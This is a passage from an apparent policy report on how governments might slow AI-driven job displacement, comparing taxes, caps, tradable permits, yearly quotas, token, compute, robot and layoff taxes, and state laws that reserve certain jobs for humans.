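The cap is now ahead by the same amount. If AI's cost falls to $2, the best rate is about 42%. The tax lets firms go to about 55%, while the cap holds them at 35%, which is closer to the best rate. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) states the general rule that a price is better when the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and a quantity limit is better when it is steeper.

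Mistakes about the size of the harm don't normally affect the choice between a tax and a cap, because they do equal damage under both. They do matter when the harm rises and falls with the cost of limiting automation, and Weitzman showed that this favours a cap. Cheaper AI could raise both, because it increases the saving from each automated task and may also take over the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into. In the example with constant harm, the tax loses its whole advantage if each unexpected dollar of saving brings roughly 50 cents of extra harm.

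A tax is also riskier if AI adapts to almost any task with equal ease. If adaptation costs rise by 20 cents for each percentage point of automation, a $1 mistake in the tax changes automation by 5 percentage points. If they rise by only 2 cents, the same mistake changes it by 50 points. Weitzman thought that cautious planners would often set quantities directly to avoid such errors.

### When retraining places run out

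A shortage of retraining places could make harm rise steeply. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, a working paper from Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, models an economy in which AI eventually takes over 35% of jobs at any speed of adoption, so that only the pace differs. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The highest yearly rate of displacement is:

peak displacement = īκ/4

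Here ī is the share of jobs that AI eventually takes over, and κ (kappa) is the speed of adoption. In a country with 100 million people of working age, a speed of 0.15 produces a peak of about 1.3 million displaced workers a year, about 20 years after automation begins. At a speed of 1.00, the peak is 8.75 million a year and comes after three years.

Displaced workers join a queue for retraining, and about a fifth of those in the queue move into new jobs each year. The congestion index is the number of newly displaced workers divided by the number who complete retraining over the same period. When it is high, waiting becomes harder to bear. Those who finish retraining push down wages in the jobs that others are training for. Some workers give up and leave the labour force permanently. In the slow case, 93.2% of working-age people end up in the labour force, compared with 85.3% in the fast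 case, a difference of about 8 million people.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a cap is safer when retraining places are scarce. Suppose a town has enough places until firms automate 40% of their tasks. Up to that point, displacing a worker causes $7 of harm, as before. Beyond it, the harm jumps to $20, but firms ignore the extra $13 because it falls on the workers. If AI's cost then falls to $2, the best automation rate is 40%.

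| Policy set before AI's cost fell | Tasks automated | Loss per task if harm stays at $7 | Loss per task if harm jumps past 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 tax | 55% | None | $1.73 |
| 35% cap | 35% | $0.40 | $0.18 |
| Total ban | 0% | $3.03 | $2.80 |
| No policy | 85% | $0.90 | $6.53 |

The tax lets firms keep replacing workers well past the point where places run out, while the cap stops them slightly too early, at little cost. If AI's cost is equally likely to fall to $2 or rise to $10, the average loss in this town is $0.86 under the tax and $0.29 under the cap. Weitzman gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them is inefficient, but offering a price and hoping enough planes turn up could be disastrous.

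Levy Yeyati's results support the cap less than this simplified version does. In the model, the share of people who leave work permanently rises quickly while adoption is still slow, from 3% at a speed of 0.05 to about 7% at 0.15. It then rises more slowly, reaching 15% at 1.20. A cap therefore helps most if it keeps the queue from becoming congested. Once adoption is fast, slowing it slightly keeps few extra people in work. Under Weitzman's rule, harm that levels off in this way favours a tax.

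It's also unclear whether firms are adopting AI too fast. The best speed in the model is 0.36, at which automation takes about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. Levy Yeyati compares this with an illustrative market speed of 0.90, or about five years. But the paper's range based on surveys of AI adoption is 0.3 to 0.6, which includes the best speed. The result also depends on weighting permanent exit five times as heavily as unemployment. Workers' total earnings over the period differ by only 0.7% between the slow and fast cases.

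Levy Yeyati would rather expand retraining than limit the speed of automation, because an economy that retrains people faster can safely automate faster. Expanding retraining works best before displacement peaks. A cap could slow automation while a government builds training centres, and the government could raise the cap as the centres open.

### A total ban compared with no policy

A government might have to choose between a ban and no policy, for instance because it can't measure automation well enough to tax it. With AI back at $6 a task, a ban costs firms' owners $1.23 per task, or about 6.1% of the wage, compared with the best tax rate of 35%. With no policy, they lose $0.90, or 4.5% of the wage, so they are slightly better off with unlimited automation than with none.

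Giving even a small weight to workers' income reverses this result. With no policy, workers lose $9.10 of income per task, while a ban costs owners only 33 cents more than having no policy. The ban is better than no policy if a dollar of workers' income counts for as little as 4 cents of owners' profit. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, this means workers get a weight above about 0.035 and owners get the rest. If workers' weight is one third or more, a total ban is better than any tax or looser cap.

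Reaching such a sweeping conclusion from such a small weight is a reason to check the model. It leaves out buyers' gains from lower prices. It also has only one industry, so displaced workers produce nothing in it, even though they recover 30% of their income.

Both omissions can be corrected by counting everyone's dollars equally and assuming that new jobs pay what they produce. Automating a task then frees a worker to produce something else, at the cost of running AI and adapting it:

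best rate = (pay in the next job − AI's cost)/k

As before, k is $20.

| Pay in the displaced worker's next job | Best rate | Loss per task from a ban | Loss per task from no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 an hour | 0% | None | $4.23 |
| $13 an hour | 35% | $1.23 | $1.06 |
| $20 an hour | 70% | $4.90 | None |

The ban is still justified after the correction if displaced workers recover only 30% of their pay, because society would spend $6 on AI, plus the cost of adapting it, to free an hour of work worth $6 in the next job. But a ban is better than no policy only if the next job pays less than about $12.75 an hour. If AI's cost falls to $2, that threshold drops to about $10.70, so a ban becomes harder to justify as AI gets cheaper.

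This calculation leaves out the possibility that AI produces more than the worker it replaces, which would favour automation. It also leaves out workers who find no other job and so produce nothing, and any value that work has beyond its pay, both of which would favour the ban. Even so, the case for banning AI from a whole occupation depends mainly on what its workers would do after losing their jobs. A 25-year-old customer service agent may soon find a job at similar pay, while a 60-year-old factory worker may never find one.

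### Permits that firms can trade

The government can also cap automation by issuing a fixed number of permits that firms can buy and sell, rather than giving every firm the same limit. In the example with AI at $6, permits for 35% of all tasks would trade at $6, the same as the tax. If AI's cost fell to $2, the permit price would rise to $10. The government would see at once that its cap had become more costly, which it might not notice with a set limit for each firm.

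Trading permits also shifts automation to the firms that save the most from it. If automating one more task is worth $10 to an insurer and $2 to a hotel, both gain when the hotel sells its permit to the insurer for $6, and the number of displaced workers stays the same. A tax similarly directs automation to the firms that gain most from it. Weitzman found that this advantage of prices over fixed limits for each firm grows with the number of firms whose costs vary independently.

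But displaced workers may not be as interchangeable as permits. If firms in one town bought most of a country's permits, they could overwhelm the town's training centres while training places elsewhere stayed empty. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A government worried about retraining could issue separate permits for each region or occupation, though this would leave firms with fewer trading partners.

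The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, included robot permits in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The scenario is mainly about safety. According to Semafor, the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes the terms for robots. Countries would let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. The US cap would be 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit would cost around $200,000.

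The reviewer expects countries to argue over what counts as a robot and how to divide the permits between the United States and China. He also thinks 2032 may be too late, because his median forecast for a large shock to employment is 2031.

A permit for each robot also limits the number of robots rather than the number of workers they replace. If a $200,000 permit lasted five years, it would add $20 an hour to the cost of a robot that runs 2,000 hours a year, but only $5 an hour at 8,000 hours. Firms would therefore run each robot around the clock, and each one could replace several workers.

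Permits for computing have a similar problem. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly cap on the computing used to run AI models for consumers, with tradable allowances, to make AI more efficient. If the cap succeeded, each unit of computing would do more work, so a similar cap on businesses might not save any jobs.

Selling permits would also raise money. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider permits for robots and computing power that the state sells and owners can trade. They judge these permits equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income, but harder to evade.

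### Permits with a price ceiling

A government can limit the cost of a mistaken cap by offering extra permits at a fixed price. Suppose it issues permits to automate 35% of tasks and sells extra permits for $8 each. While AI costs $6, permits trade at $6, so nobody buys the extra ones. If AI's cost falls to $2, firms buy extra permits until they have automated 45% of their tasks.

With constant harm, this policy loses $0.10 per task, compared with $0.40 under the rigid cap. In the town where retraining places run out at 40%, it loses $0.53, compared with $1.73 under the tax. It avoids the larger loss in both cases, though it isn't the best policy in either. This matters to a government that doesn't know which case it faces.

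The idea of mixing charges with permits goes back to Roberts and Spence's *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (1976). Weitzman (2018) credits them with the insight that the best combination must do better than a pure price or a pure quantity, because each of those is a special case of the combination. A poorly chosen combination may not do better. In this example, a ceiling of $4 would be below the ordinary permit price, so firms would buy extra permits even before AI got cheaper.

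Another hybrid is a tax that rises in steps. If the government knew that retraining places ran out at 40%, it could charge $6 per task up to that point and at least $9 beyond it. Firms would then stop at 40% when AI's cost fell to $2. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, found a drawback to stepped pollution prices. Firms on different steps pay different prices, so some cut pollution at a high cost while others could have done it more cheaply.

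### Yearly quotas

A yearly quota on automation controls its pace, but a cap on the total amount doesn't, because firms could use up the whole allowance in the first month. In the made-up occupation of 100,000 workers, a quota that lets employers cut 4% of the remaining jobs each year would match ordinary departures, so the change would take about 17 years, with no layoffs. With an 8% quota, it would take about eight years and cause about 25,000 layoffs. Without a quota, it would take three years and cause 38,500 layoffs.

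The choice between a tax and a quota depends on whether the harm comes from the accumulated total or the yearly flow. Weitzman (2018) explains that economists strongly favour taxes for climate change because the damage comes from carbon dioxide built up over many decades. Emissions over five or ten years add little to that total, so the harm from each extra tonne stays almost constant. Lost consumer spending may be similar if displaced workers stay poorer for many years, because one year's displacement would then add little to the total. But the length of a retraining queue depends on how many people arrive at once, which favours a quota.

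Governments that use quotas also have to decide whether firms may save unused permits for later. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, show that a government can reach the best outcome in every period if it keeps updating the quota and lets firms trade permits across periods, because firms anticipate the next update and adjust early. Weitzman (2018) found that when the government can't update its policy and firms know future costs before it does, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity does better than letting firms save and borrow permits.

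Letting companies save unused permits is especially risky when the permits are for displacing workers. Goldman found that companies already tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns. If they could save permits too, they might use several years' worth in one recession, when displaced workers have the fewest jobs to move into. Permits meant to protect a retraining system should expire at the end of each year. A quota that changes automatically with unemployment would be another safeguard.

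### Matching the policy to the work

A tax suits work where displaced people can find jobs with many different employers, such as office administration in a large city. Displacing a second thousand workers there would do about as much harm as displacing the first thousand, and the government can't predict how cheap AI will become. A yearly quota suits a town where one warehouse employs a tenth of the workforce and the local college has 200 training places. If the government isn't sure how many people the college could take, it can sell permits to exceed the quota at a high price.

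Different places can reasonably make different choices. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that each jurisdiction can still use the slope rule to choose its instrument, even when pollution crosses borders and governments respond to one another. That result assumes that the uncertainties in each place are independent, so it applies less well to AI, where a fall in the price of a model reaches every country at about the same time.

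A ban is the better choice when even the first automated job does more harm than good. Gates's example of jury service may qualify, since a defendant could object to a single machine on the jury. Prices are also at a disadvantage, Weitzman noted, when a pass-or-fail check is easy but measuring an exact amount is hard. A court can easily check that all its jurors are human, while a tax inspector would struggle to count how many of an accountant's tasks AI now does.

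## Designing and setting a tax

Governments can't directly measure when a machine takes over someone's work, so the tax base of an automation tax (the thing being taxed) has to be something easier to count, such as tokens, robots or layoffs. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments that want to discourage a harm to tax something close to it that inspectors can verify. Taxpayers must also be able to reduce it, or the tax can't change what they do. A government that only wants to share out the gains from AI can tax profits instead.

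*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments in the United States without recommending any of them. Ten are taxes on data centres and another ten are taxes on AI companies and their products. Only four are automation taxes that employers would pay: a robot tax, equal taxation of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Most of the options therefore target the AI industry, and would affect the decision to replace a worker only if they changed the price of AI.

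### Tokens

Businesses that build AI into their own systems usually pay by the token, so sellers already keep the records needed to tax these sales. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose adding the tax at the point of sale, as a percentage of the bill. With a 10% tax, an AI company that sells $1 worth of tokens owes 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer uses them.

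Counting the tokens is harder. Each company's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the same sentence differently, and the count also depends on the language. A dishonest company could choose a tokenizer that yields fewer tokens, or leave out of its count the hidden tokens a model generates while reasoning.

Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud company that runs the model check the token count. It would first try to verify the number from outside, using its own logs. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generated its answers. They rate the token tax as easy to audit but acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two checks. A government that started now would therefore need the third check, which is the most intrusive.

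A percentage tax on token sales avoids much of the difficulty of counting tokens, because an inspector can compare the seller's invoices with the customer's accounts. An accurate count matters more if the government charges a fixed sum per token, or if the seller gives tokens away or uses them itself.

Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt business use, so an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no tax on the AI. This exemption is a bigger problem than the audit for a government that wants to slow displacement.

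### The token-tax proposals of 2026

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the US House on 6 August. It would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models, and it does not exempt sales to businesses. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, each company would pay the larger of two amounts:

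- 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes
- 3% of its revenue from AI services and from certain dealings with related companies

These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise with unemployment above that. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses, and the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in fields such as child care and housing construction.

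In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar explained that the tax has two amounts because companies could change what counts as a token if the law taxed only tokens. Two per cent of the token value is larger than 3% of revenue only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen at a company that gives away a lot of AI. A company that sells nearly all of its AI at market prices would pay the 3%, so for most sales this token tax is effectively a revenue tax.

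In May, Casar (2026) argued in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that an AI tax should slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. He called slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", because it gives workers time to adapt. The unemployment condition is better suited to funding the jobs programme than to slowing job losses, because the tax stays at its lowest until many people are out of work, and an ordinary recession would raise it even if AI had caused none of the job losses. U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point above the official unemployment rate, so at November's 4.0% the lowest tax rates would apply.

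Other proposals are less detailed. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, describes several of them:

- Mallory McMorrow, then a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, included a "Token Tax" in a worker-protection plan. It would pay for retraining through an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund. Wossnig gives no rate for it.
- The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on AI providers for each token.
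- Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token bills, with the money set aside for displaced workers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Weinberg's company was willing to pay it.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, floated a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models.

### How high a token tax would have to be

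Suppose AI can do the work of an employee who earns $50,000 a year, using $5,000 worth of tokens. The employer saves $45,000 a year by switching. This table shows how much of that saving is left if the AI company passes the whole tax on to the employer.

| Tax | Yearly tax on this job | Employer's remaining saving |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill at its lowest revenue rate, or Amodei's levy (3%) | $150 | $44,850 |
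| Weinberg's surcharge (10%) | $500 | $44,500 |
| A 100% tax | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.30 of the wage, as in the lost-customers example (300%) | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| A 900% tax | $45,000 | None |

Even a tax that doubles the price of AI leaves the employer $40,000 better off. Removing the saving entirely would take a 900% tax, and no proposal is close to that rate. The rates in the 2026 proposals would prevent a replacement only if it saved the employer very little before the tax, perhaps because the employer also spent $44,900 a year on people to check the AI's work.

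A tax on cheap AI may therefore raise money without slowing the replacement of workers. That is a success if the aim is to pay for retraining, but the revenue is not evidence that the tax saved jobs.

Raising the rate discourages AI uses that replace nobody more than those that replace workers. For example, a bookkeeper on the same salary might use $500 of AI a year to do work worth an extra $1,200 to the firm. With a 300% tax, the AI costs $2,000, so the firm cancels it. A firm that replaces its bookkeeper with AI still saves $30,000 after paying the tax.

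An exemption for AI uses that help workers rather than replace them would be hard to write. As Gulf Today's *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026) points out, most jobs consist of several tasks, and automating one can free the worker for the others. But the same software, at the same price, may help ten employees this year and replace two of them next year.

A tax-free allowance for each employee would avoid having to judge each use. If a firm could buy $1,000 of AI untaxed for every person on its payroll, the bookkeeper's $500 would be exempt. A firm that replaced the bookkeeper would pay $15,000 in tax and lose an allowance worth up to $3,000. But a new company with few employees would pay tax on almost all its AI, even if it had never replaced anyone.

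The government also has to choose between a percentage tax and a fixed charge per token. Suppose the $5,000 buys a billion tokens at $5 per million. A 300% tax and a charge of $15 per million tokens both come to $15,000. If the price then drops to 50 cents per million, the percentage tax on the same job falls to $1,500, while the fixed charge stays at $15,000. The fixed charge fits the lost-customers argument better, because the harm stays the same when the price of tokens falls.

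But the fixed charge is now a 3,000% tax on every other use. A shop that spends $10 a year on AI to translate customers' emails would owe $300. The writer Dave Friedman raised this objection to Cuban's proposal. He estimates, according to Wossnig, that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year, so any fixed charge soon becomes crushing, or trivial if it is lowered in line with prices. AI companies could also reduce a fixed charge by redesigning their tokenizers to fit more text into each token.

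### Computing power and electricity

A compute tax falls on the processing used to train or run AI models. Either the buyer of computing time or the owner of the data centre can pay it. The economist Simon Johnson has called it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", as the Cato Institute (2026) notes in a critical survey of such ideas.

Training is a one-off expense, so a tax on it doesn't directly raise the cost of using AI for one more job. The tax may delay the next model, which would slow displacement in all jobs at once, including those nobody would mind AI taking over. A tax on running the model works more like a token tax, because the cost rises with every job the model does.

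The usual unit for a tax on computing is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit than tokens, but object that the tax falls as software improves. If a new version of a model writes the same website with half the computation, the tax halves, though the web designer has lost just as much work. An AI company can also avoid a tax on purchased computing by building its own data centre. Faivre and Cen would therefore tax companies' internal use too, at a fixed amount per unit.

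Electricity is even easier to measure, because utilities already meter it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on AI companies based partly on the energy their data centres consume, with the proceeds invested in workers. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and raise a projected $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

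A tax of this size would hardly affect employment. If electricity made up a tenth of the $5,000 cost of AI and the data centre paid 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Salinas's tax would add $50 a year to the cost of replacing the $50,000 worker. The tax would also apply to data centres that store photographs or stream films. Energy taxes are better suited to the harms that Faivre and Cen match them to, such as higher electricity bills for nearby residents, than to displacement.

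### Robots

Robots are harder to hide or move than software because they are physical objects in known places. A business that uses a robot could pay a yearly fee, or a percentage of the robot's price or of the income the robot earns. In Wossnig's model of a country that imports its automation, a 15% tax on income from robots raises revenue equal to about 1.5% of national output. Companies in the model cannot avoid the tax by moving the robots abroad, because the robots have to be where the work is.

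The weak point of a tax on robot hardware is that manufacturers can shift part of a robot's price to its software. A manufacturer that charges $100,000 for a robot could instead charge $40,000 for the hardware and $60,000 for a licence to the software that controls it. A 10% tax on the hardware would then bring in $4,000 instead of $10,000. Wossnig expects software to make up more of a robot's value as robots improve, which would make this problem worse.

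A yearly fee per robot avoids the need to value each machine, but the law still has to define a robot. If the definition covers self-service tills but not phone apps, shops can avoid the fee by replacing the tills with an app. A robot tax also doesn't cover work done entirely by software, and young workers' employment has fallen most in occupations exposed to AI software.

### Write-offs for equipment

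A government can make automation more expensive without a new tax by reducing the tax breaks for it. US businesses can currently deduct the full price of much of their equipment in the year they buy it, a rule called 100% bonus depreciation. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to end bonus depreciation for AI data centres. A draft proposal from Senator Ron Wyden in August would do the same and add a tax on data-centre operators' revenue.

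The immediate deduction is worth less than the full tax saving, because without it the company could still deduct the price over several years. At the 21% US corporate tax rate, immediately deducting the price of a $1 million machine saves $210,000 in tax. If the company received that saving in five equal yearly instalments, starting immediately, it would be worth about $181,000 today at an 8% interest rate. Ending the immediate deduction would therefore cost the buyer about $29,000, or 2.9% of the machine's price, which would change only close purchasing decisions. That percentage is within the range of robot taxes that Costinot and Werning calculated.

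The change would not directly affect many firms that use AI, because they rent it and own no data centres. The labour-law blog OnLabor notes that companies can typically deduct what they pay for an AI model as an ordinary expense. The change also would not immediately affect AI companies that lose money. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

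Supporters and opponents of these changes both appeal to neutrality but mean different things by it. The Tax Foundation wants the tax code to treat all investments alike, so it objects to singling out data centres and warns that companies may build them abroad. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants the code to treat machines and workers alike, which may require slower write-offs for AI and other automation. Leddy also quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who would end all the subsidies and predicts that companies would build the data centres anyway. If he is right, this reform too would raise money without slowing automation.

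In 2017, South Korea's government announced a cut in the tax credit for companies that invest in automation equipment. The credit was worth between 3% and 7% of the investment, depending on company size. The cut was up to 2 percentage points, so a company that bought $1 million of equipment lost at most $20,000. Journalists and academics often call this the first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy for automation.

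There is little evidence on how the cut affected jobs. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that the Korean policy could be a cost-effective way to create employment, but they describe the policy as the tax credit itself, not the cut to it. If the credit created jobs, perhaps because firms that automated went on to expand, cutting it would have eliminated some. The Korean case shows that a government can trim a tax break for automation within its existing tax system, but not that doing so protects workers or reduces investment.

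### Layoffs

A tax on layoffs targets job losses most directly. An employer pays when it dismisses someone because of automation. A firm whose employees use AI without losing their jobs pays nothing, so the bookkeeper's $500 of AI would not be taxed. The amount also doesn't depend on the price of AI or how a company counts its tokens.

This kind of tax requires proving why someone lost a job, which is difficult. Irwin and colleagues rate it as hard to audit. An employer can blame weak sales, hand the work to a contractor that uses AI, or dismiss people first and buy the software six months later. Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor of Casar's bill, has also introduced a bill that would require large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. That could produce useful figures as long as employers owe nothing for disclosing, but they will report fewer of these layoffs once each one they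 report costs them $15,000.

Taxing all layoffs removes the need to prove which ones AI caused. US states already do something similar by charging employers more for unemployment insurance when many of their former workers claim benefits. But a general layoff tax would also hit a restaurant that dismisses its cooks because it has lost customers, when it can least afford to pay.

The charge would have to be large, because the employer pays it once and saves money every year. An employer would earn back a $15,000 charge on the $50,000 job in four months. Persuading an employer to keep a worker who will retire in five years would take a charge of about $225,000, ignoring interest.

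Employers could also avoid the tax by waiting for people to leave. For a government concerned with pace, that is partly a success, since it turns sudden layoffs into a gradual decline in employment. But this hurts people looking for their first job. A layoff tax gives employers another reason not to hire them, because employers may later have to pay to dismiss anyone they hire.

### The gap between payroll and capital taxes

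Gates and Casar both argue that a tax on AI would make up for the payroll tax that employers avoid when they automate. US employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare tax, or $3,825 on a $50,000 salary. Wossnig notes that Weinberg's 10% surcharge is roughly the payroll-tax rate. But on a $5,000 AI bill, the surcharge would raise $500, about an eighth of the lost payroll tax. A token tax would have to be 76.5% of that bill to replace the full $3,825.

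Faivre and Cen consider a payroll tax on AI the most natural fit in principle, since payroll taxes pay for retirement and health care. However, they see no easy way to measure an AI worker's "pay." A government could use the salary of the person the AI replaced, but only for jobs that people once held. A company that used AI from the start and never employed anyone would have no such salary to tax.

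Instead of taxing AI, a government could close the tax gap between workers and machines by cutting payroll tax on workers. This requires no definition of AI and gives employers no new tax to avoid. In the example, abolishing the employer's share would reduce the gain from automating from $48,825 to $45,000. This could save jobs where machines are only slightly cheaper than people, the cases Acemoglu and colleagues worry about, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

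Taxes on profits are easier to collect than a payroll tax on AI, but they take a share of the gain without making it less attractive to replace workers. Faivre and Cen discuss taxing AI-related profits above a set level, perhaps by requiring companies to put their AI business in a separate subsidiary. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies.

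### Relocation and foreign models

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objects that a US tax on AI would mostly make foreign models more attractive. Friedman similarly describes a tax on domestic providers as a subsidy for foreign ones. The objection is strong if the law taxes companies for being American or for running their models in the United States, but weaker if the tax depends on where the customer is, as Irwin and colleagues propose. Many countries already collect sales taxes on foreign digital services this way.

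Wossnig tested the objection in a simulated economy that buys its AI from abroad, as Britain largely does. About 13% of national output leaves the country each year as licence fees to the foreign owner of the AI. A 10% tax on AI revenue earned in the country raises 3.7% of output, whether all the servers are in the country or only a fifth of them. Wossnig concludes that Luckey is right about the United States, where many of the providers are based, but wrong about countries that import AI.

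This result follows largely from the design of the tax, as Wossnig acknowledges, because a tax on sales to British customers doesn't depend on where the servers are. In a more revealing test, the foreign owner can record its British fees in a low-tax country. With a full set of taxes in place, revenue falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3% as the owner gets better at shifting its income. A government would need rules on where companies may record their sales.

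Friedman also argues that the base shrinks as soon as a government taxes it. Wossnig finds that it does shrink, but that the tax still raises revenue. When AI companies respond by offering less, revenue is 5% to 25% lower, yet it keeps rising with the tax rate up to 40%, the highest rate tested. Output settles at about 78% of its untaxed level. Wossnig limited the damage the tax could do in each period, so the results don't rule out a rate at which revenue would start to fall. The model also contains no tokens, so it can't be used to test Friedman's point about tokenizers.

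The simulation shows which taxes raise money, but not whether they preserve jobs. They may not if employers move the work abroad, even if the AI company stays where it is. A British insurer, for example, could set up a foreign subsidiary that buys untaxed AI and uses it to process British claims. The claims staff would still lose their jobs, and tax authorities would see an insurer paying its own subsidiary for office services. The higher the tax, the more firms would find this worthwhile.

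### Open models that firms run themselves

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. If the insurer runs such a model on its own computers, nobody sells it any tokens, so a tax at the point of sale collects nothing. According to Wossnig, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release their strongest models with open weights.

The option of running an open model limits how high a token tax can usefully go. Suppose an open model costs the insurer $8,000 a year for each job, compared with $5,000 for the AI service. Once the tax on the service exceeds $3,000, or 60%, the insurer switches to the open model. It still saves $42,000 by replacing the worker, and the government collects nothing from the tax. The 900% tax that would remove the saving on paper therefore won't work unless the government can also tax the open model.

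Faivre and Cen expect that, if the tax is low, companies that only use AI will not build their own. But downloading a finished model is much easier than building one, so this reassurance may not last. Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing data centres as well. Irwin and colleagues would keep an international register of advanced chips and develop ways to monitor how firms use them, but present both as research projects.

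Under Rep. Greg Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This spares hobbyists and researchers, but the government would have to show why the company's wage bill fell, which is also the main difficulty with a layoff tax.

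Competition from open models also makes the taxed models cheaper. In Wossnig's simulation, enough of this competition removes the AI companies' excess profits, which leaves almost nothing to tax. Employers then pay less for AI and have more reason to replace people.

A tax on the chips themselves, another of Ramzanali's options, would cover the insurer's own computers as well as the data centres. But the insurer would pay the tax when it bought the chips, and would then have a strong incentive to use them for as many jobs as possible.

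## Writing and enforcing a ban

Lawmakers writing a ban have to define what it forbids. Some bans forbid using a machine to do a particular job. Others protect an employer's current staff, limit the reasons for dismissing them, keep machines out of workplaces under a union contract, or restrict AI development. The choice determines which workers a ban protects and how easily an employer can get around it.

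### Jobs that only a person may hold

California has reserved public school jobs for humans with one short section of its education code. *AB 2148* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 June 2026, defines both a public school employee and a contractor performing services in a public school as a "natural person", the legal term for a human being. The section lists teachers, principals, counsellors and nurses, among others. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no penalty.

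The law defines who can be an employee, but it doesn't set how many employees schools must have. A school district couldn't appoint a chatbot as a teacher, but it could buy tutoring software and give one teacher 60 pupils instead of 30. Read literally, the law would also exclude bus companies and caterers, since a company isn't a natural person. The California Senate Committee on Education (2026) described the bill as mainly a statement of intent about human interaction in schools. The bill's author, Assemblymember Al Muratsuchi, also wanted to protect educators from technology that "puts their jobs at risk", according to EdSource's *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026).

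Illinois wrote a much more detailed law for therapists, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in force since 1 August 2025. The full text, *Public Act 104-0054*, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless it is "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The act prevents a clinic from replacing its therapists with a chatbot, although its stated purpose is to protect patients from unqualified providers and it doesn't mention jobs.

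The Illinois act also stops a new company from offering AI therapy without hiring a therapist. The law firm HeplerBroom notes that the act covers providers outside Illinois who serve its residents. The largest gap is an exception for self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. An app sold as self-help could draw clients away from therapists without breaking the law.

Illinois's law for community colleges, *Public Act 104-0201*, is weaker. Since 1 January 2026, colleges may not replace a course's faculty member with AI "as the sole source of instruction". State Senator Mike Porfirio said the measure would "protect the jobs of our teachers", according to The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*. Every course needs a qualified person, but because the act bars AI only as the "sole" source, it doesn't prevent a college from putting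 one instructor in charge of 20 courses that AI mostly teaches. The act also sets no penalty for colleges that break it.

### Staff whom AI may not displace

New York protects people who already work for the state or local government. The current wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), which became law on 13 February 2026. An employer's use of AI may not result in "discharge, displacement or loss of position", including a cut in ordinary hours, wages or benefits. The employer also may not transfer to AI the "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees". The rules cover state agencies, counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public universities, but not private employers. They expire on 1 July 2028, and the act sets no fine.

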